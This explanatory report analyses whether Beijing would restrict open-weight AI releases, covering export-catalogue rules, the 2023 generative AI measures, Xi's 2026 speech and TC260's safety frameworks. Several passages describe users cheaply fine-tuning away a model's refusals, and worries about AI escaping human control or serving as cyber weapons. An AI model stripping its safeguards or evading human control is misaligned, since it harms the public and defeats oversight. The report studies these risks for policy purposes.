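# Whether Beijing would restrict open-weight AI releases for safety reasons

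## What an open-weight release is and who in Beijing can stop one

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download, run and change it. Chinese companies release some of the world's most capable models this way. The best known of these companies are DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, also called Zhipu (GLM). China's leadership has endorsed the practice, but since DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, observers have speculated that the government would eventually end it. In October 2026 two ministries proposed export rules that would cover the weights of the largest models, while promising easy licensing for open releases. Observers disagree about what Beijing (the central government and the Party leadership) will do next, and whether safety would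 be its reason if it restricted releases.

### Weights, services and source code

A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. Training gradually adjusts them until the model's outputs fit its training data, which takes enormous computing power. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025), and Moonshot's Kimi K3, from 2026, has at least two trillion.

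A developer can keep a model entirely in-house or release it to varying degrees. It can let customers use the model through an app or an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. Because the weights stay on those servers, the developer can log requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer, or fix a flaw for everyone at once. In an open-weight release, users download the weights and run the model on their own machines, so the developer can no longer do any of these things.

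Open source in the strict sense also includes the training data and training code, which are needed to rebuild the model from scratch. Few developers release these. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that Chinese labs mostly keep their data, preprocessing and training code private. Published weights can also carry restrictions. The licence for Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Chinese officials usually call all of this "open source". *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 plan, written before large language models existed, and says the phrase now refers to open weights among other things.

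### Why nobody can take a release back

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight AI models "come with no undo button." A developer can delete its download page, but it can't delete the copies other people have already downloaded, and those people can share them indefinitely.

The developer also can't see what people do with a downloaded model, because the model sends no data back. If a gang were using a Chinese model to write malware, the developer would probably learn of it from the victims. Researchers who want to know how far Chinese models have spread have to rely on download counts, the number of modified versions on sites like Hugging Face (the main public library of models), and usage figures from a few cloud services. Meinhardt and colleagues say that no central source has the full picture.

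Users can also alter an open-weight model. Its refusals are learned behaviour, stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, and users can cheaply weaken them with further training (fine-tuning) on a modest amount of new data. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users eroded a model's safety training by accident, and standard tests often failed to detect this. Licence terms restrict use less reliably than a technical lock would. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

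So a government that wants to stop a dangerous model from spreading has to act before publication, because afterwards it can only restrict the next one. This matters more if developers discover capabilities late. Özcan and colleagues worry that everyone will learn a model crossed a threshold only after it has been released.

Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. That would stop a lone amateur but is unlikely to stop an intelligence service. Smaller versions are also easier to run, and DeepSeek published relatives of R1 with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. An irreversible release isn't necessarily catastrophic, though, because the model may be too weak to do serious harm.

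### *Anquan* and four reasons to restrict

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English speakers take "safety" to mean protection from accidents and "security" to mean protection from enemies, so translators have to pick one. When a ministry cites *anquan* to justify a rule, it has not yet said what it is afraid of. At least four different fears could lie behind a limit on open weights.

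Beijing might restrict open-weight releases for any of four reasons. The first is the risk of catastrophe. Someone might use a model to make a pathogen or mount cyberattacks on a huge scale, or an AI system might act outside human direction in ways people can't correct, which the field calls loss of control. The second is a narrower risk that attackers could turn Chinese weights against China's own power grids, banks and ministries. The third is that uncensored models could help dissidents organise and threaten the Party's hold on power. The fourth is that officials might want to keep a commercial or military advantage instead of giving it to rivals for free.

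This report counts a restriction as made for safety reasons if it comes from either of the first two fears, which are both about damage the model could do, by itself or in the wrong hands. Restrictions meant to guard the Party's rule or an economic lead don't count, even though Chinese officials would readily describe both goals as *anquan*. Restrictions meant to protect Chinese networks do count. A stricter reader could reasonably exclude them as ordinary national security, but that would make the test very hard to pass, since governments nearly always begin with threats to themselves.

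In practice, Chinese officials raise these fears together. When the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) explained its October proposal, its spokesperson spoke of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and core government systems, of "non-state actors", of the shared security of humanity, and of keeping AI under human control. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* includes all of these in one short report. Safety is just as hard to separate from strategic advantage. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping, China's leader, tied the protection of intellectual property directly to national security. A model that is good at breaking into computers is both a hazard and an asset. In Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Charles Li, an analyst at the security firm TeamT5, argues that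 Beijing increasingly treats such abilities as strategic assets as Chinese models catch up with American ones.

Of the four concerns, dissent is the one outsiders raise most readily, but Webster finds it the least convincing as a trigger for restrictions. Getting online in China involves several layers of identity checks, the state monitors platforms that reach large audiences, and developers train a degree of political discipline into the weights before release. An organiser with an uncensored model would still have to reach people through channels the state watches. This argument seems right, at least for models that need a server room to run.

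### Who could act

MOFCOM has the most direct legal means of stopping a weights release, because it runs technology export controls. It and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issue the export catalogue, which lists technologies that companies may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The science ministry is the junior signatory, but it co-issues every change to the catalogue.

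The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates what the public sees online. Its main instrument for AI is a set of 2023 rules on services such as chatbots, covered below. If a foreign service breaks those rules, the administration can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which means blocking it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the AI industry. The 2023 rules name it among the departments that are to manage generative AI within their own fields, but they don't give it a specific power over weights.

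The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, also has influence over AI companies. In December 2025 Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). MOFCOM reviewed the deal, the commission then led a security review, and the deal collapsed. In early November 2026 an official at the commission said that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. Such standards could be used to set conditions on release, although nobody has yet said that they will be.

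Webster assumes that the government could stop a release "through legal or other means", and there is precedent for the other means. Meinhardt and colleagues mention the campaign against China's technology platforms that began in late 2020 and reports of travel restrictions on some DeepSeek executives. A private instruction to a handful of companies would probably be enough. Webster therefore infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not regard any of them as an unacceptable risk. The inference is fair, but it assumes that somebody with authority looked at the models before they were published.

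### The 2023 rules on generative AI

Seven Chinese central government agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August that year. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep out banned content, such as calls to subvert the socialist system, and must use data and underlying models from lawful sources. When they find illegal output, they must stop it, retrain the model if necessary, and report to the authorities. Services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which include almost any popular chatbot, must go through a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Authorities can warn a provider that breaks the rules, order corrections and finally suspend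 the service.

The Interim Measures never mention weights, so they don't directly settle whether putting weights on a website counts as providing a service. Their wording suggests that it doesn't. The definition of a provider includes companies that offer generation through an API, but a downloaded file generates nothing until someone runs it. The drafting history also supports this reading. An earlier draft covered anyone who "develops and uses" generative AI to serve the public, directly or indirectly. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) explains that the final version dropped "develops" and kept only direct provision. The final version also added an exemption for organisations that research, develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public, which Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead* calls a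 pro-innovation carve-out.

Özcan and colleagues, however, write that the measures apply to open and closed models alike. Both readings can be true, because the duties attach to whoever runs the public service, whether the model behind it is open or closed. A Chinese firm that downloads open weights and builds a public chatbot on them therefore has all of these duties. Publishing the weights and doing nothing else most likely falls outside the measures. A determined regulator could try to cover it anyway, since the definition includes services offered through APIs "and other means", but that would stretch the wording.

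Even where the Cyberspace Administration has no power over the weights themselves, it has leverage over a developer that also runs a chatbot or an API for mainland users, because the developer needs the regulator's goodwill to run that service.

### The export catalogue and the TikTok precedent

Chinese law lets companies export technology freely unless the catalogue prohibits or restricts it. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a guide to the current revision by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), companies can't export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and must register the contract when they export any other technology. The catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) stresses that both are separate from China's controls on dual-use goods, which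 have civilian and military uses.

The distinction bears on Beijing's motive. *Keeping value chains at home*, by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes the civilian technology regime as unique to China and aimed at protecting domestic innovation and industrial capacity. The list's history supports that description. The two ministries first published it in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. The 2025 revision added a process for making battery cathodes, a field Chinese firms lead, and dropped three entries on building techniques. But the ministry's spokesperson also gave a security-related reason, saying that the battery technology was being put to sensitive uses.

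In 2020, the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business to an American company. Beijing then added algorithms to the catalogue (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, The Straits Times, 2026). The new entry restricted the kind of recommendation technology that decides which video a user sees next, so ByteDance could still negotiate a sale but needed a licence to hand over the algorithm. This gave Beijing a veto over a deal between two private companies, even though the entry did not cover the app itself.

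The episode shows how quickly the government can change the catalogue when the leadership wants to use it. It is less helpful as a model for open weights, because a sale has a buyer, a contract and a moment of transfer, all of which a licensing office can inspect. When a lab posts weights on a public site, they become available to everyone at once, and there is no contract to register. Until October 2026 the catalogue had no entry for the weights of large models, so the question of how to license a free public release had not come up.

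### Timeline

- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1 with open weights and a licence that allows almost any use.
- June 2025: Baidu, whose chief executive had long praised closed models, publishes the weights of Ernie 4.5.
- 15 July 2025: MOFCOM announces the battery revision of the export catalogue.
- December 2025: Meta signs its deal for Manus, which a Chinese security review later reverses.
- 17 July 2026: Xi Jinping tells the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and guard against loss of control.
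- August 2026: Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 after security reviews.
- 16 October 2026: MOFCOM and the science ministry issue Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and requires registration of exports in the meantime.
- 22 October 2026: An account linked to state television says DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly and license them abroad, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports.
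- October 2026: The security firm CrowdStrike says hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.
- November 2026: Tencent releases its Hy4 model with reduced cyber functions.
- 15 November 2026: The comment period on the draft catalogue closes.
- 19 November 2026: A US rule takes effect that limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.
- 26 November 2026: Reuters reports that Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).
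- 1 December 2026: The US Commerce Department says some data-centre operators already serving Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue.

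## The case that Beijing will keep models open

The simplest forecast is that Chinese companies will keep publishing their weights. A good deal of evidence supports this. China's leaders have praised open source since 2017, open models serve several of their goals, and a ban would have drawbacks that the whole world would see. In November 2026, less than three weeks after two ministries proposed the new export rules, China hosted an international conference with open source as its theme.

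### The record from 2017 to 2025

The State Council, China's cabinet, included the slogan "open source and openness" in its 2017 AI development plan. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the aim was to pool domestic strengths by bringing together universities, industry and government, along with public data, infrastructure and talent. Alex Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the plan also called for technology to move in both directions between civilians and the armed forces, and that its drafters expected engineers who shared their code and tools to speed up the whole field. They did not have in mind foreigners downloading finished chatbots, which did not yet exist.

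Open source later became part of China's foreign policy. Matt Sheehan notes in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) that the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had one line encouraging it. Meinhardt and colleagues see such documents as drawing an implicit contrast with the United States, which restricts chip exports and whose leading companies keep their best models closed. Chinese officials have made a similar pitch to African governments, presenting shared models and infrastructure as a way to help them build their own AI.

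In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that China "actively promotes open source development", in the wording of the Shanghai government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). He also said that China would share open-source technology and products more openly, according to a report that LINE Today carried. On the same day the conference adopted the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which promotes open-source AI across borders and refers to "equal rights to develop and use AI". Of these statements, Li's remark about products probably comes closest to addressing the release of finished models.

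The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, a programme to spread AI through the economy, encouraged academic organisations to count open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess researchers. That gives a professor a reason to share code, but it doesn't address what a company does with its flagship model. In his speech to the following year's conference, Xi Jinping connected the 15th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2026, with AI Plus, innovation and the growth of the industry, but didn't mention open source in that passage.

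These statements praise open source in general. None of them requires companies to publish their weights or promises that the state will let them. The companies mostly made that choice themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct state support, and that Li invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. The government has helped open models mainly by creating a favourable environment, although some local governments now fund projects that work with open-source communities. So the leadership endorsed something that was already working. It has put little into budgets or dedicated agencies, so the policy is cheap to continue and, administratively at least, easy to drop.

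### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi attended the World AI Conference in person for the first time in 2026, and Sheehan calls the keynote his most in-depth discussion of AI to date. Xi made four observations about how countries should develop AI (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, official English text).

Xi's first point in the speech was about openness and growth. He called AI a "rare, historic opportunity", urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and then turned to upgrading traditional industries and planning for new ones. The speech mentioned open source only once. Sheehan warns against counting every use of "openness" as another mention, because Chinese officials also use the word for trade and investment.

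Xi next said that AI must be "secure and controllable". He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control at all times. In the same passage he objected to countries that stretch the concept of national security, which Sheehan reads as a criticism of the United States. If Beijing stopped weights from leaving China on national-security grounds, foreign governments could quote that objection against it.

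The other two observations were about respect for different cultures and a larger role for the United Nations. Xi also announced 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, cooperation centres with regional blocs, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He welcomed the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. He didn't list open models among China's contributions to the world, although they would have been an obvious one.

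Near the end, Xi quoted an old saying, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes", and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Sheehan found the choice of saying striking. He cautions that he may be over-reading it, but he takes it to mean that Xi had described the current plan and that China should be ready to change it if the technology changes. In a more literal translation, the next sentence states explicitly that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control.

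What Xi meant by "loss of control" is uncertain. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials have used the term both for industrial systems that go wrong and for AI that escapes human direction, and that "controllable" once referred mainly to the state's control over its own technology. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, says the speech was Xi's first known AI-specific warning about loss of control. At a Politburo study session in January, he had applied the term to future technologies in general. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about misaligned AI as the international safety community understands it.

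News organisations mostly reported the line on open source as a firm commitment. Bloomberg, in a story republished by ThePrint, said Xi had "reaffirmed China's commitment to open development". Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) went further, reporting that he vowed to challenge American dominance by releasing open-source models, but the official text contains no such vow. Sheehan's more cautious reading fits the text better. He says Xi restated the status quo in almost the same language as the 2023 initiative. Sheehan had expected more, or stronger, endorsements if the leadership were completely committed to open source. Open models are, after all, China's best selling point with the countries Xi was addressing.

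### Why a reversal would be expensive

The argument rests partly on the speeches but more on Beijing's interests, which the speeches match. Those interests give officials reasons to keep releases going, whatever the speeches' exact wording.

The Chinese state benefits from open models in several ways. They help domestic developers build on each other's work, put Chinese technology into foreign products, give diplomats something to offer poorer countries, and pressure American companies that charge high prices for closed models. Webster adds that Chinese startups lack the chips to serve large numbers of users while training their next model, so publishing weights lets them win attention, investment and talent without serving every user themselves. A ministry that cares about only one of these benefits still has a reason to defend the policy.

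Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, makes the strongest version of the commercial case on the Trivium China Podcast. She says people in China have hoped for about 15 years to build a set of technologies that could compete with America's abroad. TikTok and the shopping sites Temu and Shein won foreign customers, but they had to compete with larger and richer American rivals. By contrast, cheap AI models that a company can run and control itself are in huge demand and have very few competitive American suppliers. Schaefer calls this a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. She thinks a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the most momentum China has ever gained, out of aversion to risk.

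The leadership has also attached its prestige to open models. *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, claims that Chinese companies are "driving the global open-source movement" while some American giants use closed models to protect monopolies. It compares building on Chinese weights to owning a house instead of renting space in someone else's "walled garden". It also cites a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies urged American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Beijing would find it embarrassing to impose such restrictions itself after state media had made this case.

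A general ban would be hard to hide. Developers around the world would notice if the next flagship models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were released without weights. They could keep using the old versions, but those would fall behind, and companies that had built products on Chinese models would start looking for another supplier. The October draft alone started people worrying. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke describes anxiety that Beijing might cut off tools that startups and research institutions have come to depend on. She concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut them off, though it isn't doing so now.

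### Open source at Wuzhen

The World Internet Conference in Wuzhen was an early test of whether the draft rules had changed the official line. Its 2026 theme began with "Open Source and Openness", and Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) describes a pavilion that displayed DeepSeek and Qwen among China's open-source achievements. Colville reports that 20 governments, including Iran's and Zambia's, sent ministers to a meeting there and promised to cooperate more closely on open source. The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Xiang Ligang, who heads the Information Consumption Alliance, an industry body, presented open source as China's distinct path in the AI race.

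Accounts of Li Qiang's keynote on 3 November differ in whether they mention open source. KBC's *Chinese Premier calls for people-centred internet development and global digital cooperation* (2026) reports that he called on countries to encourage open-source development. UDN's *李強烏鎮峰會提AI治理提倡議 反對構建「數位鐵幕」* (2026), a longer Chinese-language account from Taiwan, reports the same, along with a call to prevent technology from being abused or slipping out of control. The short official readout, *李强出席2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式并发表主旨演讲* (伍 and 商, 2026), mentions only technology transfer and knowledge sharing in the corresponding passage. The omission is weak evidence, because a summary has to leave things out and the conference banner already said "open source", but whoever condensed the speech didn't treat the phrase as essential.

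Better evidence came two days later, on 5 November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with strong cyber abilities, while the conference was still running. Officials evidently either approved of the release or didn't think it worth stopping.

Chinese commentators who defend the draft rules say the rules are consistent with support for open source. In Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues that security controls and open cooperation are compatible, citing the promised automatic licences for open-source releases. The article appeared in a Party-owned newspaper to rebut foreign criticism, so it is better evidence of the message Beijing wants to send than of how officials would treat a difficult case.

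### Webster's reply

Xi endorsed openness in the first observation of his speech and asked for control in the second, so Webster thinks it is wrong to say that Xi doubled down on open weights. Webster recognises the pairing as a formula Xi has used since at least 2014, when he called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. The 2023 rules on generative AI similarly commit the state to "equal emphasis" on development and security. Webster says officials know that these goals can conflict but insist on having both, and they haven't yet decided how to balance them for open models.

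Other specialists heard a change of tone on risk. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing for DigiChina, notes that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their speeches or mention it only in a brief catch-all reference. Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai, and had discussed it at length a few days earlier in a speech to scientists. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) quotes that earlier speech as calling AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Lu thinks Beijing takes safety more seriously now that Chinese models are near the frontier, though she leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic. The Wire China (2026) concludes that openness has suited Beijing so far but that limits may now be necessary.

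Schaefer, whose argument about lost momentum supports the optimists' case, told DigiChina that China wasn't ready to abandon open source, but in the same piece she also expected more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. She and Webster therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think Beijing wants open models and control over them, though Schaefer is more confident about which way commercial incentives push.

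Webster's reading fits the record best. It explains why Xi put the two points next to each other, and why ministries could work on export controls while the leadership praised openness. Its weakness is that almost any outcome would be compatible with an unresolved tension, so it is useful as a forecast only once someone specifies which risks would lead Beijing to restrict open releases.

### How much an endorsement predicts

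Official support for open source is good evidence against a general ban in the near future. Chinese officials watch Xi's words closely, and Sheehan points out that people throughout the system use them in regulatory fights and grant applications. Officials who want releases to continue can quote his sentence on open source, although more of the speech is about control, and those passages can be quoted to stop a release.

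Xi's endorsement of open source is much weaker evidence against a narrow restriction than against a broad ban. Suppose the government stopped one company from publishing a model unusually good at breaking into computers, while dozens of less capable models remained free to download. Xi could still truthfully say that China encourages open source. Most foreign companies that build on Chinese models would still have something to use, so Beijing would lose only part of the momentum Schaefer describes. If officials asked the company privately to hold the model back, outsiders might see only a delayed release. The arguments from prestige and cost are both about a permanent, public ban, which is the least likely form of restriction.

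Xi's speech did not mean that officials had stopped considering limits. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026), published the day after the speech, cites reports that regulators were discussing whether to restrict overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models. Three months later, two ministries published draft rules that cover weights.

Beijing has also cracked down on a favoured industry before. Schaefer describes internet platforms and cross-border e-commerce as China's best hope, before language models, of building technology that the world would adopt. Beijing still began a regulatory campaign against the platforms in late 2020. Meinhardt and colleagues cite that campaign when they warn that support for open-weight models is "by no means guaranteed".

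## The case that dangerous capabilities will force a limit

Beijing could go on praising open source and still stop one unusually dangerous model, and some observers expect that it eventually will. Their reasoning depends less on what leaders have said than on where the models are heading:

1. Chinese models will keep getting more capable.
2. At some level of capability, a model will help its users cause mass harm, for instance by making a pathogen or shutting down power grids.
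3. Nobody can recall published weights or keep users from removing the safeguards.
4. Beijing cares about harms that would reach China.
5. So at some level of capability, Beijing will stop companies from publishing weights.

The premises don't quite establish the conclusion. Officials would also have to recognise the danger before the release and prefer a ban to alternatives such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The premises are better supported than these two assumptions.

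### The evidence for the premises

Few people doubt that Chinese models are improving. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, opens with Kimi K3. Within a day of its release on 16 July, K3 overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for frontend coding (building the part of a website that users see), which no Chinese model had done before. But Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind.

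A lag of about two years behind American models affects when Beijing would impose a limit more than whether it would. If American models can do something dangerous today, Beijing has about two years' notice that its own companies may be able to publish models that can do the same. It can also use that time to strengthen its defences, which could make the eventual release less harmful.

Prominent Chinese scientists have warned that AI could soon help non-state actors cause mass harm. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they signed a statement saying that, on current trends, non-state actors with limited technical skill might acquire some state-level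 methods of cyberattack within a year. They asked governments to work together against the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks and biological misuse. A month earlier, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2026) had published a collection of essays on how terrorists and criminal gangs might misuse frontier models. The essays grew out of talks with the Brookings Institution and a mediation group in Munich. These scientists and scholars want to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and publishing a model's weights is one obvious way to spread them, but wanting that is different from predicting that Beijing will ban releases.

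Chinese experts also accept that a release is irreversible. Gu Lingyun of Peking University raised the problem in May 2026 at a roundtable convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. But Gu also described open weights there as digital infrastructure with implications for sovereignty, because a country that holds the weights doesn't depend on a foreign supplier.

China's security services support the premise that harms could reach China. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure. Both are closed American models, so a ban on Chinese open weights would not reduce the risk from either. But Chen has at least as much reason to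 fear an open-weight model with the same capabilities, because anyone could download it.

CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* argues that Beijing is unlikely to deliberately release an AI-made pathogen it couldn't contain, because it depends on working supply chains and wants the Party to survive. But a government can also allow the release of a dangerous model because it hasn't noticed what the model can do. CNAS worries about this risk. Nobody can reliably measure dangerous capabilities, so officials may set the wrong threshold for release, and a dangerous model that passes would spread around the world.

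### Who expects a limit

CNAS comes closest to making the full argument. It says that openness and security will become increasingly difficult to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, and it cites a report from early July 2026 that officials were already discussing the problem. Reuters had found that MOFCOM called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials at those meetings suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. That sounds more like protecting valuable technology than preventing harm, so the meetings are better evidence that Beijing could impose a limit than that it would do so for safety reasons.

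In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Scott Singer, the latter of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, find growing official concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). They also judge that China gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice, and they don't forecast a limit on releases. Sheehan has since argued that open source gives the Party too many political advantages for it to drop the policy, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. A narrow ban on the most dangerous models would still be compatible with these views.

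### AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

Sheehan and Singer base their reading on the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a long list of AI risks and remedies from September 2025. TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, published it with the national computer emergency response centre. Both bodies are under the Cyberspace Administration of China. Experts from universities, state-linked institutes and companies contributed, including some from Alibaba, which publishes open weights. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, writes that the drafters updated the first version after only a year because AI had advanced "beyond expectation". They counted among these advances the release of small, efficient open models, which made AI much easier to deploy.

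The drafters see two dangers in open models. A flaw in a published base model can pass into every product built on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models" if they start from someone else's weights. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of open-weight risks, but they find its single recommendation unsatisfying, which is to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Such an assessment might catch an inherited flaw, but it wouldn't stop criminals, who can misuse a capable model whether or not it has security flaws.

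The upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework warns of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. (The usual English list, CBRN, has radiological weapons instead of missiles.) According to the framework, developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basic science behind such weapons, and some systems can also look up documents while they answer. Extremists could use the combination to learn how to design, make and use these weapons. The first version of the framework covered the subject more briefly, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* shows.

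One proposed remedy is to exclude sensitive data in these fields from training. The drafters suggested it as a way to make models safer, and a developer who did it successfully could go on publishing weights. Their own example suggests a weakness, though, because if a system can look up documents, a user can supply the ones its developer left out.

As a remedy for loss of control, they propose circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, which suit open weights even less. A company that runs its own chatbot can install these controls, but once people have downloaded the weights, only the person running each copy can shut that copy down.

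The framework also grades risk on five levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors are to consider where and how widely people use a system, and how intelligent it is. These criteria fit a finished product better than a file of weights. A regulator can find out what a hospital's chatbot does and how many patients use it, but a newly released model has no settled use and no users yet. Of the three criteria, only intelligence is a property of the weights themselves. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer report any rule that would keep a developer from publishing a model at the highest risk level.

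The framework is also not binding, but it may preview rules to come. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and by October 2025 the standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading.

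Sheehan and Singer also point out that the framework covers nearly thirty risks, and that control of political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far. Labelling, the part of the framework that quickly became binding, has much more to do with controlling political content than with pathogens. The framework is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials know about the dangers of open weights, but weaker evidence that they would give up much to avoid them.

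### What came after it

TC260 replaced version 2.0 a year later. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) dates the new version to 14 September 2026 and says that the Cyberspace Administration again guided the work. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) plainly describes the irreversibility of open weights. Users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and the developer can't repair every copy at once. But the same paragraph lists the faults of closed models, whose makers design the safeguards alone and leave outsiders little chance to audit them. The committee seems to think each approach has its own weaknesses, and doesn't single out openness as the problem.

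TC260 describes the dangers in sharper terms than before. It writes that attackers can now launch complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and could even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. It calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks, and repeats almost word for word Xi's July list of legal, monitoring, warning and emergency measures against loss of control. But it still names promoting innovation as the first priority.

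Wen Yuheng, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 of the safety framework isn't mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark. He adds that it calls for stronger management of open-source safety, and that specific risks should determine how strict the measures are. According to a commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, the new version still has five risk levels, with detailed rules for each industry to follow, and TC260's list of risks inherent to AI even includes foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips and software. The list is too broad to show which risks would persuade Beijing to stop a release.

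China is introducing binding rules for AI agents first. In May 2026 three agencies, including the cyberspace regulator, told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, says would be the world's first of its kind. Both measures depend on somebody being able to watch an agent and intervene. An open-weight developer can't do this for copies of its model on other people's machines, so a strict standard might discourage developers from releasing weights even if its drafters only wanted safer agents.

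Hosts of open-source communities in China can also face penalties if they fail to check users' identities or promptly remove problematic models, according to the newsletter China Policy. That gives officials a way to take a model off a Chinese site after its release.

### Tiered governance

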